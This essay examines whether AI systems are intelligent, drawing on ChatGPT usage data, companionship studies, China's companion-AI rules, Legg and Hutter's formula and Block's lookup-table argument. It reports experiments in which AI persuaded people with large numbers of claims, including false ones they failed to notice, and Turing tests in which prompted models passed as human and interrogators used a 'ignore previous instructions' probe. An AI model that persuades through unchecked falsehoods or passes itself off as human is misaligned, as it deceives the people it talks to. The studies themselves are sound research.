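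Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations to find out what people used it for. A program removed personal details and language models sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher read them. Messages unrelated to paid work rose from 238 million a day in June 2024 to 1.9 billion a day a year later, and from 53 to 73 per cent of all messages. Their share rose mostly because people changed how they used ChatGPT over time, and much less because new kinds of user joined.

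Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80 per cent of use. Only 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 per cent were games and role play. These figures are good evidence against the popular idea that people mainly use chatbots for therapy and companionship. Marc Zao-Sanders ranked that use first in 2025, but he collected his examples from Reddit and other online sources, where people with unusual uses may be more likely to post.

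Even so, 1.9 per cent of 2.6 billion is about 50 million messages a day. The figure also leaves out some personal messages. A question about blood-pressure tablets would probably count as practical guidance, even if the asker considers it private. The sample excluded deleted conversations, people who gave their age as under 18, and people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. People probably delete the conversations they would least like anyone to see.

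Dependence is harder to measure, because the most direct test is to take the software away. Economists can instead ask people to choose between a service and money. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Collis and Brynjolfsson that used such choices to estimate that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. This shows that people would miss it, but not that anything in their lives would stop working without it. OpenAI goes further in *How people are using ChatGPT* and says that access to AI "should be treated as a basic right". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but if people need access as much as it suggests, they have a reason to worry about who can withdraw it.

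### Companionship and loneliness

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media, reported in July 2025 that nearly three in four teenagers in its national survey had used AI companions. That figure includes teenagers who tried one only once, so it is better evidence of reach than of closeness. In China, a study described by SiliconANGLE (2025) found that 45.8 per cent of university students had used a chatbot in the previous 30 days, and that those students were significantly more depressed than the others. Chatbots may have made these students depressed, or students who were already depressed may have been more likely to use them.

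Experiments can separate these explanations better than surveys. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever the participant liked).

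Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely on average but also spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers randomised only the voice and the topic, not how long participants talked, so someone whose month was going badly might have used the chatbot more for that reason.

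The randomised comparisons are more reliable, and their results are mixed on whether confiding in a chatbot harms people. Participants given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about anything they liked, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. With non-personal topics, the link between long daily use and dependence was stronger. People may therefore come to depend on a chatbot even when they use it mainly to discuss non-personal topics such as history.

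All of these effects were small. Loneliness at the start of the study predicted loneliness at the end far better than anything about the chatbot did. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so we can learn little from the trial about people who spend hours with a companion. Design did seem to affect use, as people averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. An extra half-minute is trivial for one person, but a company that changes the voice for all its users can add a great deal of time.

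### Persuasion

Software can also influence what its users think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

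The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the elite debaters included four world champions, who researched the issues for about eight hours beforehand. Their results, compared with the control group, were as follows:

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 3.3 to 6.1 |
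| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.4 to 8.5 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.8 to 8.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 6.8 to 9.7 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 7.7 to 11.8 |

The AI systems beat every group by about 4 to 8 points. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

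When the researchers then limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' own, sent at about the same speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were bad at noticing which claims were false.

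The AI therefore seems to have won largely by supplying more material. The participants' opinions moved whether or not that takes any understanding.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased giving by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

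When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also could not detect any effect on a new decision about donating, about four and a half months after the original one. A single conversation therefore has little effect on long-term opinion. They note that the amount of persuasion people encounter varies far more than the strength of each attempt, so exposure can matter more than skill.

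An assistant that someone consults every day would have many more opportunities to persuade them, but nobody yet knows whether its effects would add up or keep fading. The experiments also paired strangers, so they don't show how persuasive a chatbot would be to a person who had confided in it for a year, or whether it would still be more persuasive than a friend that person already trusts.

### China's rules on human-like services

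The Chinese government has acted on this kind of concern without first deciding whether chatbots are intelligent. In late December 2025 it published draft rules on addiction and other psychological harms from chatbots. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, called this a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, which had at first focused on how AI would affect existing controls on internet content. Five agencies issued the final rules in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

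*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes rules for services that simulate a person's personality, patterns of thought and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Because the rules use the word "simulate", officials can apply them without deciding whether the software thinks. The Carnegie Endowment's translation of the draft rules refers to products that "communicate and think" in ways similar to humans. The change may be deliberate, or the two translations may differ.

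Many of the duties correspond to the strands of intimacy. A provider must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, both measures of reach. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, it must remind them that they are talking to an AI and show how long they have been using the service after every two hours of continuous use. It must give notice before closing a service. It may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and it needs separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations.

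The rules are meant to protect users' mental health, but they also ban content that incites separatism or violates "socialist core values". Fines are modest, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation damages someone's life or health, though officials can also order a company to stop providing a service.

Large companies responded before the deadline. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reported that Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were removing features that let people create and talk to their own AI characters. Doubao directed users to a separate companion app. The law may not have been the only reason. An analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) suggested that the companies also wanted to spend less on products with limited commercial prospects.

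The shutdown was the closest thing to a public test of dependence, because it took away characters that some people had talked to for a long time. Ma and Zhang report that some users on the social network Weibo objected, citing long-term companionship, while others considered it a sensible business decision. These few posts show that some users did not see a character as interchangeable with another chatbot, but they don't show how many people were distressed or for how long.

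The rules exclude customer service, work assistants, education and services that answer factual questions, as long as these do not involve continuing emotional interaction. The woman's assistant would probably fall outside the rules, even though her company's billing depends on it and she asks it about her medicine. The exclusion is a reasonable starting point if the harm comes from imitation friendship. But Fang and colleagues' finding about non-personal conversation suggests that heavy users can become dependent on a service that offers no companion.

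### Whether attachment is evidence of intelligence

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. People confided in ELIZA, a program that followed simple rules and that almost nobody would call intelligent. The fact that people also confide in current chatbots is therefore very weak evidence that those chatbots are intelligent. Bender's account of how readers imagine a mind behind a text supports the same conclusion.

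Lasting reliance is slightly different because it can provide evidence of capability. Long conversations with ELIZA tended to turn into a game, in which people either tried to make it say something ridiculous or helped it stay coherent. But a company that has used an assistant for billing for a year and kept checking the results has some evidence that the assistant can do billing. The company's records would be more direct evidence of this, and the staff's fondness for the assistant adds nothing to it.

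The effects on people are still real. A man who stops seeing his friends because he prefers a chatbot has lost their company even if he was wrong about what the chatbot felt. His mistake may make things worse, since he might have chosen differently if he had understood what he was talking to. For claim A, then, misplaced attachment is a reason for more attention.

### Books, phones and drugs

Other things are just as intimate as AI. People keep diaries, sleep beside their phones and take drugs that alter their moods, and some depend on a drug far more than most people depend on a chatbot. Books have changed what readers believe about how to live. If closeness is a reason to take AI seriously, it seems to be a reason to take these things seriously too.

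A defender of the argument can accept the comparison, as with electricity. Governments already test and license drugs, and parents worry about phones. But the same precautions may not work for all of them.

A book on tenants' rights gives every reader the same text, but a chatbot can respond to a reader who thinks her case is an exception, and can keep responding for as long as she types. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 per cent of participants who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. The experiments had no group who read a leaflet, so they can't show how much of this came from the exchange and how much from the volume of information.

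A friend also answers back, but unlike a chatbot, she has limited time and talks to a limited number of people, and no company can replace her personality overnight. Phones already share some of a chatbot's features, because social networks choose what each person sees, and chatbots extend this.

Software that acts on someone's behalf can take the final step that a book, a doctor's prescription or a phone reminder leaves to the person. A book may persuade a woman to withhold her rent, but she still has to decide whether to do it. If she gives an agent access to her email and bank account, it can cancel the payment and write to the landlord while she is asleep. How much harm the agent could do depends on its capability, which accounts she has connected, and whether she still reads what it sends.

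## The view that capability is enough for intelligence

The colleague who calls the woman's assistant intelligent could defend the word by comparing the assistant to the woman's doctor. Nobody in the office has examined how the doctor's mind works. They think she is intelligent because she asks sensible questions, notices what a patient leaves out and is usually right. The assistant also usually answers questions correctly, so the colleague may ask why such a record is evidence of intelligence in the doctor but not in the assistant.

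This appeal to fairness is the core of the capability view. Turing made a similar appeal when he told Jefferson that people politely assume that everyone thinks. But defenders of the view disagree about what good performance proves. Some define intelligence as a kind of performance, so that once a system performs well enough there is nothing left to find out. Pelczar comes close to this in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, where he holds that a machine needs only to turn inputs into outputs much as a human brain does, whatever goes on in between. Others treat performance as evidence of intelligence, as a fever is evidence of infection. On this second view, learning how a machine works might reveal that something other than intelligence produced its good performance, while on the first view it would change nothing.

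### Breadth, depth and three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues treat performance as evidence of intelligence. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they say that people infer other humans' understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and do not "peer inside their heads to verify" it. No single test settles the question, but evidence accumulates, and they ask people to judge machines the same way.

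Chen and colleagues look for breadth and depth, according to Johnson, who described their comment for the University of California. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those domains. A pocket calculator has great depth in arithmetic but no breadth, so it lacks general intelligence. Chen and colleagues admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think that people can recognise clear cases without one.

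They also say that a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every subject, work as a human brain does or surpass people. Someone who denies that the assistant is intelligent because it sometimes invents facts would have to explain why people with false memories still count as intelligent. This is a good answer to the objection that models make mistakes, but a weaker one to a Daily Nous commenter's complaint about the pattern of those mistakes. A philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends, and others could check whether her errors fall there. The commenter thought a language model's errors were less predictable.

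The evidence comes in three tiers. At the Turing-test level, a system shows basic literacy and holds an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about practical and creative matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues judge that the best language models have reached the expert level. They do not think that failing to produce a scientific revolution counts against a machine's intelligence, because almost no human has produced one either.

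The argument works best as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains what has been observed. A system that solves olympiad problems, explains a lease and edits a short story might use a separate trick for each task. The more tasks it can do, the more tricks that explanation requires, and general intelligence becomes the simpler explanation.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin agrees that the inference has this form but thinks it fails for present computers. In a comment on Daily Nous, he pointed out that such an inference should use all the available information, including what produced the behaviour. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but a glance would not be enough if she knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. Maudlin therefore denies that it is biased to ask more of a machine,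 since the same rule of reasoning gives different results when the background is different.

Maudlin's point defeats the simplest version of the appeal to fairness. It shows that users need more evidence about the assistant than they would need about a doctor, but not that the assistant lacks intelligence. When another commenter asked whether any level of performance would persuade him by itself, Maudlin said no, because a vast look-up table could in principle give the same answers. His disagreement with the capability view is therefore one of principle, which more results would not settle.

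### What happened in a Turing test

The lowest tier of evidence includes an unusually careful experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). (Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen who wrote with Chen.) Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then had to choose which one was the person. The 1,023 games they analysed had a median length of eight messages.

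Some of the language models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with some background about the game and recent news. Others also received a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used a little slang, never ended a sentence with a full stop and mostly replied in fewer than five words. The simple chatbot ELIZA served as a check that interrogators were paying attention.

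| Machine | Interrogator chose the machine as human | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the real people it was compared with, in both groups of participants. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed by Turing's 70 per cent standard.

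It is harder to say what these results show about intelligence. The same model, GPT-4.5, scored twice as high with a persona as without one, even though the persona included an instruction not to pretend to know much about the world. If the test measured intelligence alone, a few lines about slang and punctuation should not have made so much difference. Jones and Bergen accept part of this criticism but argue that superficial tricks cannot explain the wins, because the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. That seems too strong, since an interrogator who relies on superficial signs can prefer a machine that displays them. Interrogators cited linguistic style more often than any other reason, and only 12 per cent tested knowledge or reasoning. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions.

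ELIZA's score of 23 per cent is also less of a problem than it looks. Some interrogators judged it human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and measures intelligence only indirectly. Accepting this would do little to weaken Chen and colleagues' argument, which rests mainly on the expert tier.

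### Daniel Story's objection

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought that Chen and colleagues had used "general intelligence" in two senses. They begin with the common definition of AGI as the ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks. Later they consider the objection that some of those tasks involve moving a body, and call it anthropocentric because people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it communicated only by radio. Story replied that the alien might well be intelligent but would still fail their definition, which is based on human tasks.

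Chen and colleagues could reply that their definition says "almost all", and that controlling one's limbs is not a cognitive task. But the result still depends on the choice of standard. If human tasks set the standard, they again have to choose which ones count. If any broad competence will do, the alien passes easily, but the comparison with humans no longer sets the threshold, and they need another reason to call the intelligence "human-level". Story's charge therefore seems correct, though it is weaker against the narrower claim that language models match the breadth and depth of individual people on work that can be set and answered in text.

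### A definition without human tasks

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who later worked at Google DeepMind, tried to define intelligence without depending on human tasks. Drawing on definitions they had collected from psychologists and AI researchers, they defined it as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this definition into a formula.

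Legg and Hutter use "agent" to mean anything that receives information and chooses actions, which is broader than the software agents that take steps with tools. At each turn the environment gives the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and keeps the coins if it guesses correctly. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good agent will notice this from the results and change its guess. The rewards define the goal, so one can turn almost any game or problem into an environment by choosing what to reward. Legg and Hutter require that the total reward in an environment never exceeds 1, so an agent's expected total reward lies between 0 and 1.

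The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected score there. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment's weight halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count for most.

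Suppose there are only three environments, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others gets 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.7 in all three gets 0.7 × 0.875, or 0.6125. The generalist has the higher total even though it scores lower than the specialist in the simplest environment. A specialist that scores 1 in only the most complicated environment and 0 in the others gets 0.125.

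Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a very basic learning program. Deep Blue can only play chess, which has little weight in their measure because it takes a fairly long program to describe. The learning program records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action, but tries something at random one time in ten.

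The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. When an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. A more complicated formula, 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48, produces the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then 58. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent predicts that the simple pattern will continue, and they want their measure to reward it for doing so on average.

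They do not equate intelligence with succeeding every time. They imagine a man who has won $10 on each of the first twelve turns by answering "yes" and does not know that answering "yes" on the thirteenth will get him shot. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer, although a duller player who says "no" will live.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In the toy case, this weighting can change the ranking. If the generalist scored 0.5 instead of 0.7, its total would be 0.4375 and the first specialist would win with 0.5. With equal weights for all three environments, the generalist would win, averaging 0.5 to the specialist's 0.33. The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it. On a machine that gave the third environment the shortest program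 and the first the longest, the specialist's total would drop to 0.125. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change the ranking. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent systems and reasonably simple machines, but they had found no elegant solution.

Nobody can compute the full measure. If an engineer finds a 40-bit program for an environment, she knows that K is at most 40. To prove it is exactly 40, she would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs in advance. The measure also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable, so a computer can get closer to the answer by running longer but never finishes.

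Researchers can estimate it by generating a sample of environments, testing an agent in each and weighting the scores. They have to replace K with something they can calculate, such as a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. The C-Test, an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, used this approach for letter puzzles such as "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", where the next letter is g. Legg and Hutter admired it but objected that the test-taker predicts a sequence without having to act on an environment.

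Legg and Hutter's definition makes the capability view precise, but it can conflict with the appeal to fairness, which assumes that humans are intelligent. They do not know whether humans would score highly, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. They suggest that some learning algorithms might score nearly as well as humans. The formula also doesn't settle whether the woman's assistant is intelligent, so anyone who wants to judge that has to go back to finite tests.

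### From answering questions to having a mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think that much less evidence is enough for a much bolder conclusion. Their "Whole Hog Thesis" is that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, that believes things, wants things and makes plans. They leave consciousness aside. Most writers on the subject defend or deny one mental capacity at a time, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) names Cappelen and Dever as an exception.

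Their argument begins with a simple observation. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. They then add a series of links:

- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it.
- Anything that knows something also believes it.
- Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
- Anything with intentions has goals.

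A person who accepts the observation and the links has accepted most of a mind.

Cappelen and Dever think sceptics often commit one of two fallacies. The "just an X" fallacy moves from the claim that a model predicts text to the claim that it only predicts text. A van Gogh painting is pigment in oil, but it also has the features that make it a masterpiece. A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything the model does, but Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody knows how to show this. The "performance–existence" fallacy treats poor performance as a sign that there is no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. On this view, "struther" shows little more than that ChatGPT was bad at anagrams.

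Cappelen and Dever's objection to "just an X" arguments is convincing, but their objection to arguments from failure is harder to reconcile with the rest of their case. If answering well is evidence of a mind, answering badly must be at least slight evidence against one, because an observation supports a hypothesis only if its absence would count against it. The most they can claim is that the evidence from failures is weak.

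Cappelen and Dever also need a reason to trust the observation that ChatGPT understands. They argue that people are excellent at telling things with minds from things without them, and would put the success rate well above 99 per cent. As evidence, they note that people talk to their dogs but not to their refrigerators, and that ELIZA fooled its users only briefly, if at all. But until recently nearly everything that could hold a conversation was human, so people could have achieved the same success rate by recognising other people, and that skill would be useless with ChatGPT. Cappelen and Dever raise this worry themselves, and answer that readers readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But writers decide that those creatures have minds, so readers never find out whether they could have detected one themselves.

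Cappelen and Dever say they are not defining a mind by what it does, and they accept that something could behave like a person and have no mind. They compare this to finding Jones standing over a corpse, knife in hand. Jones might be innocent, but that bare possibility gives nobody a reason to doubt his guilt. This is a good reply to purely imaginary counterexamples, but it would fail on a film set, where people often stand over corpses with knives. Engineers trained ChatGPT on human writing so that it would produce humanlike answers, and someone who knows that is, like Maudlin's shopper, closer to a visitor on the film set.

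### Prediction as the whole story

Critics often say a language model merely predicts the next word. The survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a dispute between people who credit the models with humanlike capacities and people who attribute their success to shallow pattern matching. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, rejects the contrast because he thinks intelligence is prediction.

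In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) writes that nobody expected an excellent next-word predictor to become "a real AI", but that this seems to have happened in 2021 with LaMDA, a Google language model. Jamaica Gleaner's *Is AI really ‘intelligent’?* (2026), a review of the book, explains the biology behind the claim. A bacterium survives by predicting events that affect it, and single neurons learn to predict short sequences. Agüera y Arcas holds that brains are literally computers and that intelligence consists of performing functions that grow more complex as prediction improves.

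He supports this picture with an experiment on random code. His team filled a virtual "soup" with 64-byte tapes. A program repeatedly picked two tapes, joined them, ran them as code and returned them to the soup. After about five million rounds, self-copying code had taken over. The experiment suggests that functional order can arise without a designer, but it does not show that self-copying code is intelligent. It supports his claim about language models only if life and intelligence are the same sort of process.

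His view improves on an appeal to performance alone because it addresses how the results are produced. Agüera y Arcas takes intelligence to be prediction, so the objection that a model "only predicts" doesn't count against the model on his view. But his definition is broad, and the review asks whether a kidney, an amoeba or a leaf would also be intelligent. If so, the colleague who calls the assistant intelligent in order to compare it with the doctor has said something true but weaker than intended.

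### The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered Chen and colleagues in *Nature* and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that success on benchmarks is not general intelligence. They say that "AGI" originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, citing Legg and Hutter, and that Chen and colleagues have lowered this standard.

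They worry that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill and that developers often train models on the benchmark itself or on similar material. They cite medical research in which models kept giving correct answers without key information but became unreliable after small changes to the questions. A model that answers correctly without the information it needs has probably found another way to the answer, which may not work with a real patient.

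A defender of the capability view can accept all of this, because it requires only more capability. In the toy case, a tester who used only the simplest environment would score the specialist at 1 and the generalist at 0.7, and so rank them in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues might fairly reply that they rely on many kinds of evidence, including conversation. But if developers have trained their models on material that resembles most of the tests, more tests help less than they seem to.

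Some of the supporting claims are now out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that models "struggle with long-horizon reasoning". METR has since measured time horizons long enough that this no longer holds for software tasks that a program can grade. It may still hold for work that requires judgment, where METR found the models weaker.

They also played down proofs of "isolated" open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They said some of these problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. The description "isolated" becomes less accurate with each new proof. They also cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that the proofs came mainly from quickly searching and recombining known techniques. Because that is a claim about method, more proofs alone would not refute it, but a proof that introduced a new technique would count against it.

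The economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. It is too early to check the ten-year estimate. Even if both are right, they don't show that AI lacks intelligence, because a firm can employ brilliant people and make no money from them. Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not part of it.

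The other main objection is that similar behaviour can have different causes, so a correct output does not show that a system has the capacity a person would have used to produce it. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that this does not demonstrate abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond what the birds had trained on. They say something similar about language models, which often agreed with people about how reliable news sources were but used different criteria.

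The pigeons are a less clear case against the capability view than they seem, because the ways to check whether a pigeon has the concept of a person, such as showing it drawings, silhouettes or a person walking into the room, are also tests of behaviour. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. They would add that if two systems did equally well in every possible environment, any difference inside them would not matter. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can therefore use Legg and Hutter's standard to demand more generality, but they need another authority for the claim that the cause of behaviour matters in itself.

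Nobody can test a system in every environment, so even a strict defender of the capability view has a reason to find out how a system works. Suppose the assistant has given good advice about common tablets for a year, and the woman then learns that it does so by recalling combinations that appear often in medical texts. Its record has not changed, but she now has a reason to ring the pharmacist when her doctor prescribes something rare.

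## The view that intelligence depends on how the results are produced

If the assistant only recalls common combinations of tablets, the colleague who calls it a text machine may say that it was never intelligent about tablets, even when its advice was right. On the process view, he could be correct no matter how good its record is, because intelligence depends on how the assistant reached its answers.

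People already judge each other's intelligence by how the results are produced. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones lets one grandmaster open, makes the same move against the other, waits for the reply, and plays that reply on the first board. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Anyone who discovers this stops thinking that Jones is a genius, although his moves are just as good.

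### A machine that stores every reply

Block's main example is a machine that handles conversation roughly as Jones handles chess. He used it against a careful version of the idea behind the Turing test. On this version, a system is intelligent in conversation if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. This standard doesn't depend on how gullible the judge is. It also survives a standard objection to defining mental states by behaviour, that an actor can fake pain without feeling any, because it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly, whatever the questions, without being intelligent.

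Block's machine would do it as follows:

1. The programmers fix the length of the test at an hour. A typist can type only a finite number of different things in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. They list every conversation in which one side's contributions all make sense. To keep that side consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. They record the whole list on tape.
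4. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
5. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and continues like this until the hour is up.

Block imagined a machine that replies sensibly to whatever a judge types, but only by matching sentences against a list. He wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the only intelligence it exhibits is its programmers'. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun before the test began. He concluded that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces its replies also matters.

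Block thought that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the resulting intelligence would be the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even though her parents did a great deal to produce it. He therefore did not accept that every program owes its cleverness to the people who wrote it. The machine he describes is different because somebody else has already thought of each reply.

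In a footnote, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, without any programmers. Its basic fault is therefore that its processing is so simple, and the programmers' wit only explains why it fools people. Critics often complain that language models echo the people who wrote their training text. Even if that is true, a model is not like Block's machine unless its processing is just as simple.

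Block accepts that an intelligent system may work differently from people. He imagines Martians who trade with humans, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists from both planets then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from human ones. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. He claims only that at least one kind of process rules intelligence out. His machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which he admits he cannot define.

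Maudlin asks for more than Block does. In his comment on Daily Nous, he says that people attribute intelligence to others when they think those others do something appropriately similar to what they do themselves. He also concedes that nobody understands how people do it, so his standard is hard to apply to an unfamiliar machine because nobody can compare the two processes in detail. Block's standard is easier to apply, but it excludes only very simple machines.

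### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

There are 27<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>143</sup>, possible messages of exactly 100 characters that use only the 26 letters and a space. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so even with one message stored on every atom, there would be room for only one message in 10<sup>63</sup>. Most of these messages are gibberish, but a judge may type gibberish to see what happens, so the machine needs replies to those messages too.

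Block considered a similar objection, counting only meaningful sentences. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation uses 100 sentences, the list would contain about 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every case one can coherently describe, including cases that physics forbids. Maudlin likewise calls the size of the table irrelevant because the example is conceptual.

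They are right if their opponent defines intelligence as good performance. Pelczar, who asks only that a machine turn inputs into outputs much as a brain does, has to call Block's machine intelligent or change his account. But performance can also serve as a test, and a test needs to be reliable only for machines that could exist. If nobody can build the look-up machine, an hour of sensible conversation is good evidence that a system works some other way. Block's example is therefore a weak objection to Chen and colleagues, who treat performance as evidence of intelligence.

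Daniel Dennett suggested changing the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. A look-up search grows this way because each extra sentence multiplies the number of conversations on the tape. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also thought the condition would be hard to state properly. If a system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not count as intelligent, since human minds may only delay it for long enough. If delaying it is sufficient, a smaller version of his machine may count as intelligent.

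Block had in mind a smaller version of the table machine. Its programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, add some of ELIZA's tricks, and aim only to do as well as ordinary people, who misread sentences and get bored. Block suspected that such a machine might be physically possible. If he was right, the argument from size rules out only the full table, and a tester still has to watch for simpler ways of getting through an hour of conversation.

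Maudlin also concludes that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. A language model is certainly not Block's table. One with 175 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, takes up about 350 gigabytes, which could store 3.5 billion messages of 100 characters. That is a negligible fraction of 10<sup>143</sup>, so the model has to work out most of its replies, and the dispute is about whether the way it does so counts as intelligent.

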